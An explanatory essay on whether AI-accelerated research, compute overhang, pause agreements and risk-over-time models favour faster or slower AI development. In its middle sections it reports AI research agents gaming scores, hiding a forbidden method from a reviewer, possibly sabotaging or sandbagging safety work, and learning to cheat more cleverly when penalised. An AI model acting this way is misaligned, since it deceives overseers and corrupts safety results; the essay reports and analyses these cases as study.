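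OpenAI gives automated alignment research as one reason for the project, since an AI that can do AI research can also do safety research. But it adds that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the same weekend, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers of faster progress and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

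### If AI speeds up both kinds of research

If safety research is already behind capabilities research, keeping pace with it is not enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI becomes a useful researcher today. Without its help, people would need another 36 months to build a dangerous capability and 60 months to learn how to handle it.

| Invented case | Dangerous capability arrives | Adequate safety knowledge arrives | Safety gap |
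|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the research | Month 36 | Month 60 | 24 months |
| AI makes both kinds six times as fast | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| The same, but safety teams spend six months vetting the AI before they use it | Month 6 | Month 15 | 9 months |
| AI makes capability research 6 times as fast and safety research 15 times | Month 6 | Month 4 | None |

If AI makes both kinds of research six times as fast, safety knowledge arrives more than four years sooner but still after the danger, as it did when everything went twice as fast in the earlier example. In general, let *A* and *B* be the months of capability and safety work left at human speed. If AI makes capability research *c* times as fast and safety research *s* times as fast, safety knowledge arrives first only if *B*/*s* is less than *A*/*c*, or equivalently, if *s*/*c* is greater than *B*/*A*. Speeding up both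 equally therefore doesn't change which comes first, however large the speedup. In the example, *s* has to be more than 5/3 times *c* for safety knowledge to arrive first.

The gap shrinks from 24 months to four, but as many new systems would appear in those four months as in 24 months at human speed, and people would have less time to respond to each.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind researchers consider it plausible that AI will automate enough research to start a runaway loop, in which AI systems produce more and better AI systems that do still more research. This would leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. Partly for that reason, the researchers expect that AI may have to do more of the safety work.

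They also assume that capability won't jump far ahead of inputs such as computing power and research effort, which would let developers test their methods as capability grows. They make no assumption about how long each stage lasts, so a developer could pass through every stage in order and still have no time to act on the test results.

### Trusting the AI before it becomes dangerous

For AI to do safety research, developers need a system they can trust with the work before anyone has a system that can escape human control. Carlsmith expects that an AI able to escape would also be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts, partly because it would eventually have to align the systems it built for its own purposes. So somebody will probably have an AI capable of the research before any loss of control. He worries about whether people can get it to do that research safely. An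 AI secretly seeking power could sabotage its results, or hold back good ideas while appearing to do its best.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matching capability tasks. This shows that an AI can do safety research poorly without secretly planning to. If Astra's weakness is typical, AI will speed up safety research less than capability research.

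Tests can also miss serious problems. Anthropic reported in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models that its pre-release tests had not warned of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

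In the Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. The monitor caught them partly because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models might not.

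Developers could use a weaker model they already understand to align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on automated behavioural audits. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through the full training, closed 72%.

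This is the most direct evidence so far that one generation can help align the next. But the early version had already received some training related to alignment, and the 65% came from the kind of audit on which Sonnet 5 was trying to get high scores. The audits covered only the ten known failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that capability research might also slow down if developers can't trust their AI systems, because unsafe or uncontrollable systems are hard to use for automated research. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring, since companies will want to solve problems that hold back every use of AI. But he cautions that a system could be reliable enough to improve a capability score and still be unreliable on the hardest safety questions. He also thinks companies might learn to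 trust AI across the sciences only after automated capability research had used up much of the time that alignment needed.

### Checking the work

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people judge it. The first kind, which includes a lot of capability research, has a number to improve. The second is normal science, in which people check whether a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is right. The third is conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking about it. He is optimistic about automating alignment research that resembles normal science, and he hopes this will give people better tools for checking the conceptual research. Chen's agents worked on problems of the first kind, but whether a very capable system is safe depends partly on conceptual questions.

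Automated safety research that is hard to check can go wrong even when the AI isn't sabotaging it. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between a programme that finds no way to align the next system and one that produces a flawed method developers believe in. In the first case, developers know they have failed and can stop, but in the second they build the next system with false confidence.

AI can also help with the checking. In the Kirgis study, the agents' own AI reviewer identified many of the flaws that human experts later named, and it never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the stricter reviewers recognised quality or would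 have rejected any paper. *Aligning Autoresearch* also tested current research agents on locating reward hacks and found that they weren't good enough at it.

For now, people have to do some of the checking, which limits how much faster the research can go, just as serial work does. OpenAI expects this kind of bottleneck in AI research generally, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

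Good benchmarks reduce the need for human checking, but Chen and colleagues expect even automated feedback to slow down. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training. Some harder failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so each test of a fix would also take days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

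### How much of the labour goes to safety?

Even trustworthy, checkable AI labour does little for safety if developers use it for other things. Suppose a company has 20 safety researchers and 80 capability researchers, and AI adds the equivalent of 1,000 more. If the company assigns 5% of the AI labour to safety, safety labour grows 3.5-fold and capability labour almost 13-fold. At 20%, both grow 11-fold. The company has to assign just over 30% to safety before safety labour grows more than 5/3 times as much as capability labour, as the earlier example requires. This assumes that research speeds up in proportion to labour, which overstates safety progress if much safety work has to happen in sequence.

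Companies decide how to divide resources between safety and capability research, and they have strong commercial reasons to favour capability. They also find other uses for resources that safety measures free up. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the computing power it gave to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. Anthropic's 14-day rule gives its safety teams a head start with each new model, but it doesn't by itself give them more chips.

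Carlsmith says automation could fail for lack of time, computing power, money or staff, even after developers have a trustworthy AI researcher. Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, which he calls nebulous. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

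This is Lifland's judgement, and he gives no estimate of how much AI would speed up safety research. But his group's forecasts include AI that fully automates AI research, so he isn't assuming that AI will be a poor researcher. Someone who expects alignment within two years would have to explain why AI will help more with safety than with capability, or why so little safety work remains.

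## Does faster progress now prevent a sudden jump later?

The many years of slowdown Lifland has in mind would restrain AI developers, but chipmakers could keep producing better and cheaper processors throughout. The resulting overhang of unused computing power could make AI capabilities jump when development resumed. Those who worry about this argue that steady progress now is safer because developers use new chips as they arrive and everyone has time to learn from each generation of AI.

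### How a jump would happen

What AI can do depends on both computing power and methods. Suppose the computing power a developer can afford doubles every year. If the developer stops for three years, its next model can use eight times as much as its last one. Without the stop, it would have trained models with two and four times as much along the way, and people would have seen how those behaved. A jump can also happen without a pause if chips accumulate for years before somebody finds a method that uses them well.

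The size of a jump after a pause depends on how much of the lost progress developers make up. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares two simple models. In one, developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate, so the pause delays all later progress by its own length. He expected the truth to lie between the two.

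The next table uses invented numbers. AI has just reached level 4, it normally advances one level a year, and level 10 is dangerous.

| Invented case | Years at level 4 | Years at levels 5 and 6 | Years at levels 7 to 9 | Level 10 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 2 | 3 | Year 6 |
| Three-year pause, developers make up all the lost ground at once | 3 | 0 | 3 | Year 6 |
| Three-year pause, they make up half of it at once | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | Year 7.5 |
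| Three-year pause, they make up none of it | 4 | 2 | 3 | Year 9 |

Even with full catch-up, the pause doesn't make the danger arrive sooner. It replaces two years at levels 5 and 6 with two more years at level 4, which is worse if researchers learn more from stronger systems. The case people really fear is a six-year pause with full catch-up, because AI would then go from level 4 to level 10 without anyone having studied the systems in between. If developers catch up only halfway, the pause still gains a year and a half. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says people often conflate these cases, leaving it unclear whether they think a pause would do harm or just help less than it seems to.

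### From Bostrom to Altman

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed hardware overhang, in which chips accumulate before anyone knows how to build a machine as intelligent as a person. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he thought more hardware would make an intelligence explosion faster, leaving less opportunity to respond and less chance of limiting how much hardware the AI could reach. It would also let small projects compete, which he expected to be less careful. He thought a possible benefit was a better chance that a single decision-maker would end up in charge, but on balance he considered more hardware bad. He also thought it was probably bad for machine intelligence to arrive sooner.

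Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, drew a different conclusion from the same worry in February 2023. He wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. (Takeoff is the move from the first AGI to much more powerful successors.) A passage quoted in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. They thought an early start would be easier to coordinate and would probably leave "less of a compute overhang". Altman also expected developers would probably have to slow down together at critical moments, and thought the leading ones might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models.

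Altman's reasoning puzzled some readers. One commenter said that if AGI arrived within a few years, developers would still have plenty of room to add computing power, so the overhang would be large. Another took Altman to mean that after a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The commenters then distinguished ten years of continuous work from ten years of inactivity followed by a quick success. Only the second leaves a stock of chips unused for AI, so Altman's argument works better against stopping and restarting than against a long, steady approach.

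### Christiano's half year

In a 2023 discussion with the Conjecture researchers, Paul Christiano called it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring forward the arrival of advanced AI by only half a year. Advanced AI also depends on growing investment, better chips, trained people and finished products. More impressive AI speeds these up, but by less than a year, because they have their own lead times.

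Suppose that 6 early years and 4 late years remain before AI becomes dangerous, and that somebody makes a year of early progress overnight. The early period shrinks to 5 years, but the danger arrives after 9.5 years instead of 10, so the late period grows to 4.5 years. In the earlier example, where development went twice as fast throughout, both periods got shorter.

| Value of a late year, in early years | Total value before | Total value after |
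|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 26 | 27.5 |

Christiano himself described the middle case, where hurrying neither helps nor hurts. If a share *r* of the lost time is regained later and a late year is worth *v* early ones, hurrying by a year changes the total value of the time by *rv* − 1 early years, so it helps only if *v* is greater than 1/*r*.

He claimed only that the effect "claws back a lot of the apparent costs", not that faster progress was good on balance. He thought that progress had probably stopped being beneficial around the time of GPT-3, in 2020. He guessed that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, the world might have reached its 2023 level of AI in 2018, then moved more slowly and had more time to respond. A ten-year head start would have brought that level forward by five years, the same ratio of one half. He also admitted that he might later decide he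 was wrong about 2023, if it turned out that really good safety work began only once researchers had systems that let them study the risks.

The estimate favours speed less as the danger approaches. Christiano thought most of the safety community's work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe. With *v* at 10, hurrying is worthwhile even if only a little over a tenth of the lost time comes back. But if the danger is already close, a year now is worth about as much as a year later, and hurrying loses half a year. Later progress also has less time in which it could slow down.

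Nobody has measured *r*. A participant in the same discussion reported preliminary, unpublished work on AI and other technologies that found no sign that a large advance slowed later progress. That would put *r* near zero, although the data were limited and the analysis was not rigorous. Another participant described an extreme case in which using up an overhang is the only step left before AGI. Doing so would then bring AGI immediately and gain no time later.

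### Are there unused chips?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues, against Bostrom, that researchers with a promising AI would already be running it on about as much hardware as they could get. On its account, Bostrom would have to believe that they were willing to pass up profit. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* applies this argument to recent conditions, treating a shortage of AI chips as strong evidence that a pause would not lead to a sharp jump, since developers were evidently using all the chips they could buy.

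A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* replied that the shortage suggests the opposite. If Nvidia released three more generations of its graphics processors during a three-year pause, each four times as good at running AI models as the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power. That estimate is generous, because the generation the commenter used as a yardstick came two years after its predecessor. At that pace, the same money would still buy about 8 times as much after three years. The shortage means that developers have no spare chips today, but they could still have many more after a pause.

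They don't need to leave chips idle for this to happen, because they can quickly switch chips between uses, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra.

It is less certain that chips would keep improving during a pause. Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) that a ban on AI progress would slow chip progress too, because AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, the chips Google designs for AI. He also expects that investors would move their money elsewhere and, more slowly, skilled people would leave the field. Much depends on what the pause covers. If it stopped only the training of the largest models, companies could still sell their existing models and would want chips to run them. Researchers could also keep improving methods with smaller models, so most of the overhang would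 remain.

The overhang argument also counts against making more chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say Sam Altman used overhang as an excuse to rush ahead and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* makes the same complaint.

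Altman's conduct doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Someone could defend him by saying that anything that speeds up AI before takeoff, including more chips, slows the takeoff. A commenter on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* answered that an earlier start means a slower takeoff only if the end date is fixed, and more chips can bring the end date forward too. People who fear an overhang could ask for slower growth in chips instead of faster progress in AI.

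### A smooth path to the same system

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that using every available chip would keep progress gradual. They point out that the change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was gradual but still too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and soon afterwards a thousand AIs could each be thinking much faster than a person. They see a lot of room for AI to become more efficient, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

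They add that training itself creates an overhang. Chips that spent months training a model become free when the training ends, and the developer can use them to run many copies of it. Even a developer that trained on every chip it owned would therefore have many chips available to run the new model as soon as it was ready.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly object that even gradual progress leads to a system nobody knows how to align. Growing more AIs as early as possible, they write, does nothing to solve the problem of making AIs care about what their designers want. Defenders of the overhang argument could accept this, since they claim only that gradual progress gives researchers more time and experience with each kind of system. The value of that depends on whether researchers can use the experience to align AI. Anthropic's automated researchers did so for known, measurable failures, but Yudkowsky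 and Soares think a solution for much smarter AI is too far off for this to be enough.

### What happened with other technologies

Heninger also looked for past overhangs. He went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from a database of 135 cost and production records and from 21 case studies of sudden advances. He was looking for cases where something external interrupted a steady trend and better inputs then caused rapid growth back towards it.

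Heninger's closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other purposes, and did not resume in earnest until a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Speeds rose very fast for two years, then stalled again without quite returning to the old trend. Heninger notes that few people put money into such cars, and that somebody might have used a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

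The graph for optical cables looked even more like an overhang, with a pause and then a rapid return to the trend, but the pause happened because the next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once. Heninger also considered Prohibition in the United States, which ended in 1933. He couldn't find good figures on production costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in the cost of alcohol.

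Readers suggested the battleship limits that the great powers agreed to at the Washington Naval Conference as an example of overhang. One commenter on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* calculated that American aircraft carrier strength, counting small carriers at 30%, grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Another replied that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. Heninger then checked total tonnage and found a possible overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but for none of the other great powers. He also learned that the data were unreliable, and kept his conclusion that overhangs are uncommon.

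Heninger searched several hundred graphs, but hardly any contained a pause with an outside cause, so his search is weaker evidence about AI than its size suggests. In the best example he found, something like an overhang did follow the pause. The search is better evidence of how rarely governments stop a technology and then release it completely. Heninger's example is recombinant DNA research, where scientists stopped all experiments in 1974 and replaced the ban with strict guidelines the following year. He still considers an overhang in AI plausible and worth worrying about, but he thinks progress after a pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate.

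### Growing chips and agreements to pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how an overhang could affect an agreement between two rival countries. As in his earlier model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the countries decide, so the speed of research at a given level of capability doubles every year. At full speed, it takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

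Under Gan's formula, a full-speed programme that starts after a pause of *D* months takes 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × 2^(−*D*/12)) months, where 1.83 is the proportion by which research capacity grows over the original 18 months.

| Pause at the start | Chips | Time from restart to finish | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Keep growing | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | Keep growing | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
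| 12 months | Frozen until restart | 18 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | Frozen until restart | 18 months | 24 months |

If chip capacity keeps growing during a pause, faster progress afterwards makes up roughly half of the lost time. That is close to Christiano's ratio, although he was considering a speed-up instead of a pause. If chip capacity stays frozen until development restarts, progress follows the same path as it would have without the pause, but later.

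The overhang also causes problems during the pause, because either country could secretly resume development. Gan assumes that one country is six months behind. If it cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. This takes longer than six months because the follower gets most of its progress from the leader's ideas and has fewer left to copy as it gets closer. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. Neither country has advanced in the meantime, but each has less time to notice and respond if the other cheats.

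Gan then asks when both countries would still want the agreement. In his main example, keeping to it is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds, but loses 1.5 if the other finds out in time and they end up in a race. It has no reason to cheat if the chance of timely discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to monitor each other more intensively to keep the chance that high. At some point, the monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each gains from avoiding a race, and they would no longer want the agreement.

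With Gan's assumed costs, this happens when the response time falls to 6.9 months, which is 18.9 months into a planned 36-month pause. If computing power doubled every three months, it would happen after 10.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8, close to the last month the example can cover, and if monitoring cost twice as much, there would be no agreement. Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. He also assumes that a country gains a decisive advantage by overtaking its paused rival, though in his simulation the original leader still finishes first after the scheduled restart.

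The shrinking response time is a serious problem for long agreements such as Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Limiting chips as well would help, since the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model falls only because its research capacity grows. If that capacity stayed fixed, a secret programme would still need 12 months to catch up however late in the pause it began, and monitoring would not need to intensify. Plan A already has inspectors count chips and audit data centres, which would provide some of the information needed to enforce a limit.

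Limiting chips would not be enough if algorithms kept improving, since better algorithms let the same chips do more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for restricting both computing power and research on better algorithms, because capability could keep growing through either one if it were left unrestricted. It expresses hope that the research restrictions could be fairly narrow, but accepts that they might have to apply broadly within AI.

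Gan treats the growth of computing power as given, so his model can't show how an agreement would change investment in chips. If Heninger is right that demand would fall, the response time would shrink more slowly than Gan calculates. If a government expected the agreement to fail, it might buy more chips, and the response time would shrink faster.

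## Does delay carry dangers of its own?

If two countries agreed to pause AI development for three years and kept to it, they would still face dangers from nuclear weapons, pathogens and existing AI systems during that time. People who favour speed say that these dangers add up during a pause, and that advanced AI could reduce them. Whether they are right depends on how much of the risk comes with each passing year and how much comes with each new advance in AI.

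### Time and steps

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. State risks accumulate with the time spent in a given condition, while step risks come from moving to a new condition, however long the move takes.

A family with a faulty gas boiler faces a state hazard. The boiler could leak on any night, so two months with it are about twice as dangerous as one. Replacing the boiler carries a step hazard, because the fitter might make a mistake while disconnecting the gas. The family runs that risk once, whether the fitter comes tomorrow or next month.

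If the danger is *h* per year and a stage lasts *t* years, the exposure is *h* × *t*, and the chance of surviving the stage is e^(−*ht*). Ten years at 1% a year give an exposure of 0.10 and a 90.5% chance of survival. Getting through the stage twice as fast halves the exposure and raises the chance of survival to 95.1%. Speed does not change the risk from a step that has a 5% chance of disaster however long it takes.

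The family can safely call the fitter sooner, but they shouldn't ask the fitter to finish in half the time. Similarly, AI developers who hurry to the next system usually have less time to study the last one, which can increase the step hazard.

Stopping one technology doesn't keep everything else the same. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, gives the example of campaigners who held back nuclear power while demand for electricity kept growing, which led to more coal use. A halt to AI would likewise leave people relying on whatever they used instead.

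### A model in which speed saves lives

Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued since 2020 that stagnation is more dangerous than it looks. In *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, he suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to care sufficiently about safety. If so, stagnation would keep humanity in that dangerous period.

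He later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). They ask which rate of technological growth makes an existential catastrophe least likely over the whole future. They count a catastrophe as existential if it kills everyone or permanently reduces human welfare to roughly zero.

In the simplest version of the model, the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology. Some levels are more dangerous than others, for example because people have learned to make a virus but not yet a vaccine. Total exposure is the yearly danger at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up across all levels. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each level, so it reduces the total.

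In an invented example, the world faces a danger of 0.1% a year for the next 20 years, then 2% a year for 10 years, and then reaches a level of technology with no danger.

| Invented case | Exposure by year 20 | Total exposure | Chance of surviving throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 0.02 | 0.22 | 80% |
| Twice as fast | 0.11 | 0.11 | 90% |
| Technology stops for good today | 0.02 | No limit | Falls towards zero |

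After 20 years, the slower world still has its ten dangerous years ahead. The faster world has had more than five times as much exposure by then, which makes speed look like a mistake. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this the illusion of risky growth. They conclude that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down, even when concern for long-run survival is not.

Stopping for good looks worst in the table because even a small constant danger eventually makes catastrophe certain. But at 0.1% a year, it would take 220 years to build up as much exposure as the whole journey at the present pace. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly argued that stagnation might be better if the danger ahead is very high compared with today's. A stop could also be temporary, and people could use the time to make the dangerous stage safer, but in this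 version of the model they don't learn anything just because time passes.

The result also holds only if the danger falls fast enough for total exposure to be finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary burst of speed doesn't change that. The result doesn't cover a burst that causes later progress to slow, as in Christiano's estimate that a year gained now brings advanced AI forward by only half a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of such a burst ambiguous, since it shortens the early stages but lengthens later ones, which may be more dangerous.

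### Growth and the willingness to pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let a planner give up some consumption to reduce the danger. New technology may make the world more dangerous, but it also makes people richer, and richer people will pay more for safety.

Suppose a person who consumes *c* has wellbeing of *B* − 1/*c*, where *B* is a constant. If consumption doubles, one more unit adds only a quarter as much wellbeing as before, while staying alive is worth more. The person will therefore give up at least four times as much consumption for the same small reduction in risk, though only twice as rich. With preferences like these, people spend a larger share of their income on safety as they get richer. Danger can first rise with technology and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

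A planner who expects the future to be rich also chooses more safety at every level of technology, because there is more to lose from a catastrophe.

Both effects require policy to respond to growth. When it doesn't, faster growth can increase the danger, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner show. In their example, they multiply the level of technology by a policy factor that falls as 1/(1 + *t*)² regardless of technology, where *t* is the number of years from now. Total exposure is this product summed over all future time. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, total exposure is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, total exposure grows without limit and catastrophe is certain, because policy improves at the same rate as before and doesn't keep up. AI could pose the same problem if legislation and safety research don't speed up when AI development does.

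The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version linked danger to consumption, while technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks (*Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of his paper). The newer model meets part of this objection by making danger depend on technology. But it still measures technology by how much people could consume with it, so in the model any advance that makes the world more dangerous also makes it richer. A cheap method for making a pathogen might make the world more dangerous without making it richer.

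Another economic model, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), reaches a less favourable result. In a world run by transformative AI where nobody reduces the risk of extinction, faster growth raises the yearly risk. In one version of the model, the risk keeps rising with consumption, and in another it levels off at a maximum. Neither version includes a safe stage that people could reach sooner by hurrying.

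### Danger in the steps themselves

A faster pace can't shorten a danger that comes from development itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, which corresponds to step hazard. Their examples are a laboratory working on new viruses and an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. To include this risk, they make the yearly danger proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta).

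Since a faster world spends less time at each level, the total step hazard is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, the total doesn't depend on speed, as with the boiler. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total. A value above 1 means experiments are more dangerous when done at the same time than one after another.

The next table again uses invented numbers, with a state exposure of 0.04 and a step exposure of 0.16 at the present speed.

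| Speed compared with the present | State exposure | Total exposure if ζ is 1 | Total exposure if ζ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| The same | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Double | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

When ζ is 1, faster development is always safer, but each further increase in speed reduces risk by less because the step hazard remains. When ζ is 2, the safest speed is half the present one. If the two starting exposures were swapped, the safest speed would be double the present one.

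Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, they explain that a conflict between state and transition risk can make the safest rate finite, but that it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. A rate can be above zero and still well below the present one, as in the last column of the table, so this result doesn't support 2PM's conclusion that slowing technological progress usually makes the failure of civilisation more likely.

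### Does the result cover AI?

This is a result about technology in general. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give three conditions under which it would apply to AI:

1. AI will soon speed up technological development across the board, so that faster AI means faster technology of every kind.
2. Danger depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of development.
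3. Policymakers will make the best trade-off between consumption and safety.

Someone who accepts all three conditions should want faster AI development, even if reducing existential risk is their only goal. OpenAI's automated research intern and similar systems lend some support to the first condition. The second is doubtful for AI if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that researchers learn less about each generation of models when the next one arrives sooner. Each step would then become more dangerous as development speeds up, pushing ζ above 1.

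The third condition is hard to meet, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite other researchers who dispute it. The White House accord has no penalties and was signed after several serious incidents, so it doesn't look like the choice of a planner who has found the best trade-off. If policymakers fall short, acceleration could still reduce the danger, but the model no longer shows that it would.

The two economists add that their result has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular parts of AI development. A government could therefore accept the argument and still hold back the most dangerous kind of AI while encouraging medical research.

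### The risk of delay and the cost of delay

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are concerned with the chance that delay makes a catastrophe more likely. Delay may also mean that more people die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. These two concerns are easy to confuse because both make waiting sound dangerous.

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of eight billion people. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths. A year's delay that reduced the chance of human extinction by half a percentage point would then save 40 million people alive today in expectation, but lead to 62 million deaths that AI would have prevented.

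Someone could reasonably oppose the delay for that reason, but the reason doesn't show that speed produces safety. In this example, speed makes the world less safe, and anyone who chooses it has decided that the benefits are worth the extra risk.

### What living people gain from haste

Bostrom's paper is mostly about the harms of delay. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease probably will before long. The patient might wait for a better surgeon, but not indefinitely.

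He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, he expects medicine to keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33%.

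Developers can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom supposes that the chance of disaster at launch starts at *p* and falls by a fixed proportion each year, with a continuous rate of decline *r*. People die at a rate *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it. Expected years of life are highest if the launch comes after

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years,

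or at once if this is negative. He sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. The chance that the launch kills everyone is then still about 19%. If safety research cut the risk by 50% a year, the best wait would be 3.9 years and the remaining risk about 3%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also shows how the best length of delay changes as Bostrom adds assumptions. In every row below, the risk falls by 10% a year.

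| Assumptions, each added to those above | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People are moderately averse to gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

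These dates depend heavily on the assumed death rate. With *m*₀ at 1/40, 2.5% of people die each year, about three times the share implied by Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. The rate is higher because the formula spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old. The formula therefore overstates how many people would die during the next few years of waiting. With the actual death rate, the best wait in the first row rises from 8.1 months to about 11 years if the risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 years to about 20 if it starts at 50%. The true figures would be somewhat lower, because more of today's people will die each year as they age.

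Medical progress without superintelligence would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years. He works out what happens if death rates fall, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

### Fast to the harbour, then a short wait

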